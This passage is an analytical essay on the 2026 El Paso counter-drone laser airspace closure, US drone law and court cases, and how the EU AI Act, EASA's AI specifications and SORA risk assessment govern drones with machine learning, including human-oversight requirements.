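Flying's *Pentagon Anti-Drone Laser Prompts 2nd Texas Airspace Closure* cites a preliminary internal report, first described by the New York Times, which found that CBP had not told the Pentagon it was flying a drone there. The soldiers therefore treated the drone as unknown. The Patriot crew who shot down the British Tornado in 2003 made a similar mistake when the aircraft failed to identify itself.

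### Who may do what

Shooting down a drone in the United States may be a federal crime, because the law treats drones as aircraft. Congress first exempted the Pentagon in the defence bill for fiscal 2017, through section 130i of Title 10 of the US Code. It gave Homeland Security and the Justice Department similar powers in 2018. All three must coordinate with the FAA.

The FAA has authority over the airspace itself. According to the blog View from the Wing (2026), it closed the El Paso airspace under a provision that lets it restrict flights for national defence. The provision also requires the FAA to consult the Secretary of Defense. Both sides therefore had a power they could use quickly and a duty to consult each other about it.

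Ditlevson argued that section 130i requires the Pentagon to coordinate with the FAA but not to get its approval. He has a point, since Congress could have written "approval" if it had wanted to give the FAA a veto. Duckworth replied that the same law requires the two agencies to carry out a "risk-based assessment" of the effect on the airspace before the Pentagon uses the power. Even if the two agencies spoke often, the Pentagon did not meet its duty if the FAA never received the data for that assessment.

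Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversees aviation, wrote that the El Paso deployment "likely violated the law". Her letter, published in the committee's *Cantwell Demands Federal Agencies Immediately Address Coordination Failures, Aviation Safety Risks* (2026), also says that at a classified briefing on 4 March, leaders of all three agencies admitted serious failures. Her legal claim is the opinion of a critic of the administration, and the briefing's contents are not public.

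### The missing feedback

A control structure for El Paso, like the one in the analysis of the Orlando drone show, would show the FAA controlling the aircraft and CBP controlling the laser. Both agencies' commands affected the same few miles of sky, but neither had authority over the other, so each depended on the information the other chose to share.

The FAA did not know how far away the beam could harm an aircraft. It also did not know far enough in advance when and where CBP would fire. It could not order CBP to stop, so it gave the only order it could and closed a circle of airspace 20 nautical miles across. This was a defensible choice given what the FAA knew. However, the FAA had no good excuse for not warning the hospitals, because it issued the notice three hours before the closure began and could have called them in that time.

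Notice given only minutes before firing is not much use. At 250 knots, the usual speed limit below 10,000 feet, an airliner at the centre of the circle needs about 2.4 minutes to leave it. A controller might get one aircraft out in time, but assessing an unfamiliar weapon, or finding another hospital for a patient already in the air, takes much longer.

The soldiers at Fort Hancock lacked a simpler piece of information, that a CBP drone was in the area. CBP knew exactly where the drone was flying, so a shared list of government drone flights would probably have prevented the shot.

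Such a link also needs regular testing. Duckworth recalls that in May 2025, after a near miss at Washington's Reagan airport, investigators found that the hotline between the airport's control tower and the Pentagon's helicopter controllers had not worked for years. About three months before the near miss, an Army helicopter and an airliner had collided near the same airport, killing 67 people.

More agencies will soon need these links, because in December 2025 Congress allowed trained state and local police to disable drones too. The Associated Press' *What to know about the counter drone technology that triggered the closure* warned that this could make events like those in El Paso more likely. For every agency to warn every other directly, three agencies need three links, but ten need 45. If each agency reported to a single shared service instead, ten agencies would need only ten links.

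### Testing the laser

In early March, FAA and Pentagon officials met at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico to test the laser. Testers fired it from various distances at the fuselage of a Boeing 767. According to Military Times, the assessment found that the laser's automatic shut-off reliably prevents unsafe shots, and that the beam could not cause catastrophic damage to an aircraft even if the shut-off failed.

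The shut-off runs a series of checks each time the operator presses the button. For example, it checks that the laser is pointing away from protected zones and has locked onto its target. If any check fails, the laser doesn't fire.

On 10 April, the FAA and the Pentagon announced a safety agreement that allowed use of the laser along the southern border. The FAA (2026) said the system does "not pose undue risk to passenger aircraft". If that is correct, the El Paso closure protected passengers from a fairly small danger, although the FAA could not have known this in February without the Pentagon's data.

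The result warrants caution because the manufacturer, AeroVironment, conducted the demonstration and the announcement contains no measurements. A beam too weak to burn through a fuselage might still injure a pilot's eyes. Demirjian also reported in *FAA says military can use anti-drone lasers in U.S. airspace* that the FAA had reopened El Paso's airspace under pressure from the White House, and that members of Congress worried it had approved the laser under pressure too. These concerns don't make the assessment wrong, but they are a good reason to publish the data.

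The shut-off would not have prevented either of February's mistakes, because the operators did not know what they were targeting. The laser can be locked onto a balloon or a CBP drone, pointed safely away from every airliner, and still pass all its checks. The tests dealt with the danger of hitting the wrong thing beyond the target.

### What changed by December

The military resumed shooting down drones at the border in August, as DefenseScoop reported in *After back-to-back airspace blunders earlier this year* (2026). CBS News reported in *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon* that by early September the laser had brought down 11 drones in less than two weeks, and that military officials claimed drone activity at the border had fallen by 75%. Two weeks is a short period, smugglers may have moved or waited, and the 75% figure comes from the organisation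 that wants to keep using the weapon.

*El Paso drone operators impacted by new FAA drone restrictions* (Gallegos, 2026) reported that in October the transportation, defence and homeland security departments restricted drone flights up to 400 feet within 1.15 miles of the border. This time the departments announced the restriction together. With fewer private drones in the strip, an unknown drone is more likely to belong to a smuggler. But soldiers still can't tell a smuggler's drone from a CBP drone unless CBP tells them where its drones are flying.

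The Pentagon has also chosen four directed-energy weapons to field and test at bases in the United States (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases*). The FAA says the government will build the White Sands method of assessment into future systems from the start. This would be the most useful result of the dispute, because the FAA would get its data before anyone fired the weapons. However, the announcement says only that the Pentagon will "continue to coordinate", so the two sides could repeat their argument about permission over the next weapon.

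As far as is publicly known, Congress has not received all the information it asked for. On 13 March, Duckworth asked the inspectors general of the three departments for a joint investigation, but it is unclear whether they opened one. In June, a House committee approved amendments to the annual defence bill that would require the Pentagon to report on the closure and its coordination with the other agencies (Lopez, 2026, *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport*). It is unclear whether the amendments will become law.

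### A city's drone rules in court

The federal government and a town can also come into conflict over the same airspace. In December 2016, Newton, a suburb of Boston, passed an ordinance requiring owners to register their drones with the city. It also banned flying drones out of the operator's sight, below 400 feet over private land without the landowner's permission, or over city property without the city's permission. Michael Singer, a Newton doctor with an FAA drone certificate, sued in January 2017. That September, in *Singer v. City of Newton*, Judge William Young struck down all four rules.

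Singer had argued that federal law bars all local regulation of drones. Young disagreed, because the FAA had said that states and towns could regulate some matters. He instead considered whether each rule conflicted with federal law. The registration rule conflicted because the FAA intended to be the only registrar. The rule about keeping drones in sight also conflicted, because the FAA already regulates this safety matter and can waive its own requirement.

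Young struck down the two rules about permission because they would have left drone pilots almost nowhere to fly. Federal rules generally keep small drones below 400 feet, and Newton required permission to fly below 400 feet over private land and at any height over city land. Young thought this amounted to a ban, which Congress had not wanted. He left the rest of the ordinance alone and said that Newton could redraft the rules he had struck down.

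In a 2023 fact sheet, the FAA accepted that towns may still regulate land use, including where drones take off and land, and may protect privacy. Newton could therefore refuse to let a company launch drones from its parks, and the police could charge someone who used a drone to film through a bedroom window. But a town can't set flight paths or altitudes to make flying safer.

Residents can refuse to let anyone launch a drone from their land, and they may be able to sue for trespass or nuisance if drones fly very low over it, but shooting a drone down is illegal. In *United States v. Causby* (1946), a case about military aircraft passing 83 feet above a chicken farm, the Supreme Court held that landowners own at least as much of the space above the ground as they can occupy or use. The Court did not set a height, so a resident can't be sure that a delivery drone at 100 feet is trespassing.

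A later case gave states more freedom to regulate drones. Texas bans drones from flying low over prisons, large sports venues and facilities such as refineries, and restricts their use for surveillance. Journalists challenged the law in 2019 and won in the trial court. In *National Press Photographers Association v. McCraw* (2023), a federal appeals court reversed the ruling and held that federal law did not override the flight bans. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024. Young's ruling doesn't bind judges in other cases, and the appeals court's decision carries much more weight in Texas. Texas also prevents its cities from making most drone rules, so El Paso has less freedom than Newton.

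### How long each settlement took

| Means | Example | Time taken | What remained unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral closure | FAA closes El Paso's airspace | Three hours from notice to closure; reversed after seven and a half more | Whether the laser was safe |
| Agreement between agencies | FAA and Pentagon, April 2026 | 58 days after the closure | Whether the Pentagon needs the FAA's approval |
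| Legislation | House amendments requiring a report | Nearly four months to pass a committee | Who decides when the agencies disagree |
| Court ruling | *Singer v. City of Newton* | Eight months from lawsuit to ruling | Which rules other towns may make |
| Court ruling with appeals | The Texas drone law | Five years | Whether courts elsewhere will agree |

Closing the airspace is the only one of these measures that works within hours, so the FAA needs to keep that power. But a closure stops aircraft without preventing anyone from firing a laser. About two weeks after CBP's shot led to the El Paso closure, the military fired the same type of laser near Fort Hancock.

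Courts are slow, but they give reasons that other people can use. A town drafting an ordinance today can read Young's decision and avoid Newton's mistakes. Young could also rely on the clear principle that federal law prevails over a conflicting local rule. No such principle ranks the FAA above the Pentagon, and federal agencies rarely sue each other, so their disputes usually go to the White House. In February, the White House got the airport reopened within hours, but the agencies still had to find out whether the laser was safe.

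Congress could specify who decides when the FAA and the Pentagon disagree, and how quickly. The June 2026 amendments call only for an account of what went wrong. The agreement was the most useful settlement because it produced tests as well as a decision. It took 58 days, but the two sides had already been in contact for more than 14 months, so they had time to run the same tests before the laser was lent to CBP.

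## European aviation law and the AI Act

Unlike the El Paso dispute, which was between agencies with separate powers over the same airspace, the overlap in Europe is between two laws. A delivery drone that uses machine learning falls under both the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, and Regulation 2018/1139, its basic law on civil aviation. Lawmakers settled most of this overlap in advance by letting aviation regulators write the detailed rules, provided they consider the AI Act's requirements. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still drafting those rules.

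### Which law applies to a drone

The AI Act's strictest product rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by the laws listed in Annex I and requires a third-party conformity assessment.

The AI Act's duties apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, such as lifts and toys. Section B includes cars, trains, ships and aircraft. Under Article 2(2), only a few of the Act's provisions apply to high-risk AI in Section B products, and none of them directly specifies how a drone manufacturer should design its AI or who should supervise that AI.

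Point 20 of Section B covers aviation, but only the design, production and sale of unmanned aircraft and their equipment, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Another law firm, Squire Patton Boggs, expects many AI systems used in aircraft to count as high-risk because aircraft need type certificates. Given the wording of point 20, that seems too broad for airliners, but it makes little practical difference because the Act's high-risk duties would not apply directly to airliners either way.

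Article 108 of the AI Act amends the aviation regulation so that when the European Commission adopts detailed rules on AI safety components, the Act's high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account", according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. These requirements, in Articles 8 to 15, cover risk management, training data, documentation, logs, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

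"Taken into account" is a weak instruction, because the Commission could consider a requirement and still adopt something milder. Article 108 also leaves out the duties of organisations that use AI, such as the Article 26 duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Aviation law already has rules on training, licences and accident reports, so the gap is probably smaller than it looks.

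When a drone runs on a general-purpose model, the Commission supervises the model's developer, while the aviation authorities remain responsible for the drone.

### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026. It kept and extended the arrangement for aviation.

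| Subject | AI Act as adopted in 2024 | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties for Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Aviation rules that must take the requirements into account | Aircraft, air traffic management, drones | Also aircrew, air operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers |
| Real-world tests of AI in Section B products | No provision | Member states may allow them under Article 60a |
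| Machinery | Section A | Section B, with AI requirements to follow in machinery law |

The one-year delay matters less for drones than for lifts, because drone manufacturers had no direct duties to postpone. Article 108 has applied since 27 July 2026, but it has a practical effect only when the Commission adopts a new aviation rule, and it sets no deadline for this. The Omnibus says only that sector laws will incorporate the requirements "in due course".

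The Commission's obligations are firmer for machinery. It must add AI requirements to the machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must provide protection consistent with the AI Act's and reflect its duties on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. There is therefore a deadline for the requirements covering a warehouse robot that loads parcels onto a drone, but not for those covering the drone. The title of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) did not mention the machinery law, which suggests that lawmakers added this change during negotiations.

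The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI used only for convenience, efficiency or better performance no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. For example, software that chooses a drone's speed to save battery power is still a safety component if it can misjudge the remaining charge and bring the drone down on a street, even if the manufacturer regards it as performance optimisation.

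Article 60a lets member states allow companies to test AI in drones and other Section B products under real conditions. A state must first adopt a framework and notify the Commission, and each company must agree on a test plan with the responsible authority. The framework must include most of the conditions in Article 60, the Act's existing article on real-world tests, including oversight by qualified people with the authority to do the job.

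However, Article 60a omits the last of those conditions, that people can effectively reverse and disregard the AI's outputs. Lawmakers may have left it out because nobody can reverse a turn that a drone has already made. Adapting the condition would have been better, since a pilot can often override the next turn. Aviation rules still apply to the tests and may fill this gap.

### What Article 14 requires

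Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the AI, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it, and detect faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
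- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

The stop function is the easiest to verify. An inspector can order a stop at every stage of a flight and time the response, and should repeat the test with the radio link cut. Deciding what counts as a safe state is harder, since a drone hovering over a motorway with three minutes of battery left is safe only briefly.

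A test of a human override has to include the time a person needs to understand the situation. If a drone is 20 seconds from a collision, its pilot needs 15 seconds to see that the software has chosen a bad route, and the drone needs eight seconds to turn, the override comes three seconds too late even if it works perfectly.

An authority can test whether an overseer understands the system only by running trials with people. It could put 20 trained operators through simulated flights with a hidden fault and count how many notice it in time. If 18 do, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%, so a trial this small can't establish that a design is good, though it can reveal a bad one.

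Automation bias is the hardest item to verify, partly because Article 14 only requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. An on-screen warning might satisfy that, even though experiments with AI agents found that warnings can fail or even increase trust. Measuring the bias would be more useful. Suppose operators who judge pictures of landing sites without software wrongly approve 5% of the dangerous ones, but approve 30% when software has wrongly labelled them clear. The software's advice has then added 25 percentage points to their error rate, and Article 14 sets no limit on that increase.

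Technical standards could set limits and test methods, but they are late, and the Omnibus cites this delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. For drones, EASA has to set many of these limits and methods itself.

### EASA's levels of AI

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, a draft set of specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA says the draft responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI and should also make it easier to extend the rules to other parts of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the notice was the first part of a two-stage proposal and that the consultation would last three months.

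In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) sets out four levels of AI. The drone examples in this table are illustrative.

| Level | What the AI does | Example | EASA's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions | Software sorts old flight logs | Not in the 2025 proposal |
| 1: assistance | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | Software marks nearby aircraft on the pilot's screen | Draft specifications |
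| 2: cooperation or collaboration | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | The drone turns away from an aircraft while a pilot supervises | Draft specifications |
| 3: advanced automation | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | A fleet avoids aircraft with nobody watching | Draft guidance |

According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the 2025 proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and a second notice was due in 2026. EASA's paper for a September conference does not list that notice among the agency's recent work.

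Level 3 is the main gap. EASA released the third issue of its AI guidance for comment in June, and comments closed on 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the issue explores operations in which the human user is remote or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which follows explicit rules or logic. The guidance may shape later rules, but it isn't binding.

The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 could be difficult to apply to fleets. A pilot who supervises ten drones and can override each one appears to be using Level 2 AI. If all ten need help at once, nine have to manage without the pilot for a while, which is much closer to Level 3. EASA could classify an operation by the pilot's workload in the busiest plausible minute instead of by the pilot's formal powers.

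### Evidence of human oversight

EASA wants the evidence at every level to match the safety risk and how much people rely on the AI. In its paper, EASA states that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks authorities to check whether the person's expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions.

At Level 1, a person still makes the decision, so the evidence mainly has to show that the person understands the output and its limits. EASA's paper suggests that software tools used by approved aviation organisations may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. Verification may not be independent if checkers anchor on the software's answer, so the organisation should show that they can find errors without seeing that answer first.

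Level 2 needs stronger evidence about alerts, overriding and recovery, because the AI acts before anyone approves. EASA also expects Level 2 systems not to manipulate their users or encourage attachment, according to its slides *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. In drone operations, a system that presents its advice too confidently could discourage a pilot from overriding it.

EASA's paper raises but does not answer the question of who remains responsible for a decision at Level 3. A company could name a responsible manager, but if nobody is watching the flight, the evidence has to come from the automatic safeguards and what the company did before takeoff.

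### Learning assurance

Aviation engineers traditionally check software by tracing each piece of code to a written requirement. That doesn't work well for a neural network, which learns its behaviour from examples. EASA addresses this with learning assurance, which checks the data and the training process as well as the finished model. The main difficulty, as Aviation Today (2021) reported from an early EASA paper, is guaranteeing that a model trained on a sample will perform adequately on data outside that sample.

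The UK CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* lists problems with machine learning, including incomplete data, unintended functions and limits on how well people can understand a model. A special condition is a set of extra requirements for a design that existing rules don't adequately cover. EASA has also used special conditions to apply its AI guidance to certification projects before general rules exist.

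Suppose a drone's camera software has to detect other aircraft. Its developers test it on 1,000 pictures of aircraft, 900 in clear air and 100 in haze. It detects 99% of the aircraft in clear air but only 60% of those in haze, or about 95% overall. If the drone then flies along a coast where half its encounters with other aircraft happen in haze, the software will detect just under 80% of them.

The developers should find this problem during learning assurance, because they have to define the conditions in which the drone will fly and show that their data represent those conditions. They could then collect more pictures in haze or prohibit flights in haze. Prohibiting flights is cheaper, but someone has to measure visibility and cancel flights when it is too low.

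By the rule of thumb used for the Orlando pilot's record, even with good data, developers would need about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the software misses fewer than one aircraft in 1,000. Frames from the same video aren't independent, so they don't count as separate encounters.

### A drone flight under SORA

Permission to fly a drone depends less on how much the AI decides, which determines EASA's levels, than on whom the drone could hit. The EU's drone rules divide flights into an "open" category, which needs no prior permission, a "specific" category, which usually needs authorisation based on a risk assessment, and a "certified" category for the highest risks. European authorities use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) for the specific category. This example uses the tables in SORA 2.5, which JARUS, an international group of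 aviation authorities, published in 2024 and EASA has since adopted.

A delivery drone has a wingspan of 2 metres and a maximum speed of 30 metres a second. It flies beyond its pilot's sight, 100 metres above countryside with 200 people per square kilometre, in uncontrolled airspace with no airport nearby.

**Ground risk.** The drone belongs in the column for aircraft up to 3 metres across that fly at up to 35 metres a second. In that column, the ground risk class is 3 for fewer than 5 people per square kilometre, 4 for fewer than 50, 5 for fewer than 500 and 6 for fewer than 5,000. The drone is therefore in class 5. The company has to use the highest density along the route and in the safety buffer around it, so one village with 800 people per square kilometre would put the whole flight in class 6.

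**Mitigation.** The company fits a parachute and shows in tests that it reduces the risk to people on the ground by about 90%. A tenfold reduction lowers the ground risk class by one, so the final class is 4.

**Air risk.** SORA has four air risk classes, rising from *a*, where the drone is very unlikely to meet another aircraft, to *d*. Flights below 500 feet (about 150 metres) in uncontrolled rural airspace are in class *b*. For these flights, the company must plan how to detect roughly half of the aircraft nearby, and receivers that pick up broadcast positions may be enough. A crop duster that doesn't broadcast its position could therefore go undetected in Europe too, but the drone would still have to give way to it, which the American Part 108 proposal would not require.

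**Assurance level.** Ground risk class 4 and air risk class *b* give a Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL) of III, on a scale from I to VI. Without the parachute, the level would be IV. SORA then sets how robust each safety measure must be, which covers both the measure and the evidence for it. These are the main demands on the crew and their equipment:

| Safety measure | SAIL III, with parachute | SAIL IV, without parachute |
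|---|---|---|
| Operating and emergency procedures | High | High |
| Crew training | Medium | Medium |
| Coordination between crew members | Medium | Medium |
| Fitness for duty | Medium | Medium |
| Design of the crew's screens and controls | Low | Medium |
| Recovery from human error | Low | Medium |

At SAIL III, the company must test its emergency procedures in flight or in simulations and have a competent outside party validate them. It must have a training syllabus and teach the crew theory and practice, including teamwork. It must also set duty and rest times and log them.

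The parachute doesn't lower any of those requirements, but it lowers the standard for screens and controls. At the low standard, the company can evaluate them by inspection or analysis. At the medium standard, it has to use demonstrations or simulations, which are much more likely to reveal that pilots misread a display. The lower standard fits SORA's aim of limiting total risk, because a parachute makes a crash less harmful. But the parachute doesn't make the display any clearer, and a company that can afford one can probably also afford to test the display with a few pilots.

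SORA also requires evidence that the drone will stay out of neighbouring areas where more people may be at risk. But the SAIL does not depend on how much AI is on board, so the same drone would get SAIL III whether a pilot or a neural network decided when to turn. EASA's proposed AI specifications are therefore an important addition to SORA.

The parachute could also affect whether the AI Act classifies the drone's AI as high-risk, because it lowers the SAIL from IV to III. EASA normally verifies a drone's design itself for SAIL IV, while a declaration is often enough for SAIL III. It is unclear whether EASA's verification counts as the third-party assessment that makes AI high-risk under Article 6(1). If it does, the same AI could be high-risk only when the drone has no parachute.

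### One AI law or many

The best argument for a single AI law is that some failures are the same across products. A camera system trained on too few hazy images is dangerous on a drone, a car or a crane. With one set of requirements, a supplier could prepare the evidence once, and a regulator with no AI specialists could not ignore the problem. The Omnibus itself describes the high-risk requirements as covering risks that product laws don't, such as unpredictable model behaviour and bias.

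A law that applies across industries also gives the public a minimum level of protection that doesn't depend on how close a regulator is to its industry. Aviation regulators work with the same few manufacturers for decades, which gives them expertise but can also make them too sympathetic to a manufacturer's deadlines.

The case for sector regulators is strongest for detailed requirements. A crane can usually reach a safe state by stopping where it is, but a drone has to land somewhere. Aviation authorities already license pilots, certify designs and collect accident reports. A second authority assessing the same drone would add cost and could demand a change that the first had rejected. The AI Act's general requirements also depend on standards that are not ready, whereas EASA has already applied its own guidance to individual projects.

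EASA's proposal has some of the advantages of both approaches. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposal's requirements as technology-independent and meant for all aviation sectors, so the proposal works as a common AI law within aviation. Slides published by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, match EASA's objectives to articles of the AI Act, including Article 14. Readers can use such a comparison to check whether EASA has left anything out.

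For products that remain in Section A, the Omnibus lets the Commission limit AI Act duties where a product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases. This could remove duplicate paperwork without reducing protection, provided the Commission compares what the two laws achieve and not just whether they mention the same subjects.

The arrangement for machinery is the best model for aviation. It lets specialists write the rules but sets a deadline and a minimum level of protection that the rules must provide. Lawmakers could set the same terms for EASA and the Commission, with a later deadline for Level 3 if the evidence isn't ready. Until then, authorities could refuse to authorise flights with no human supervision unless a company shows what would replace each ability that Article 14 gives an overseer.
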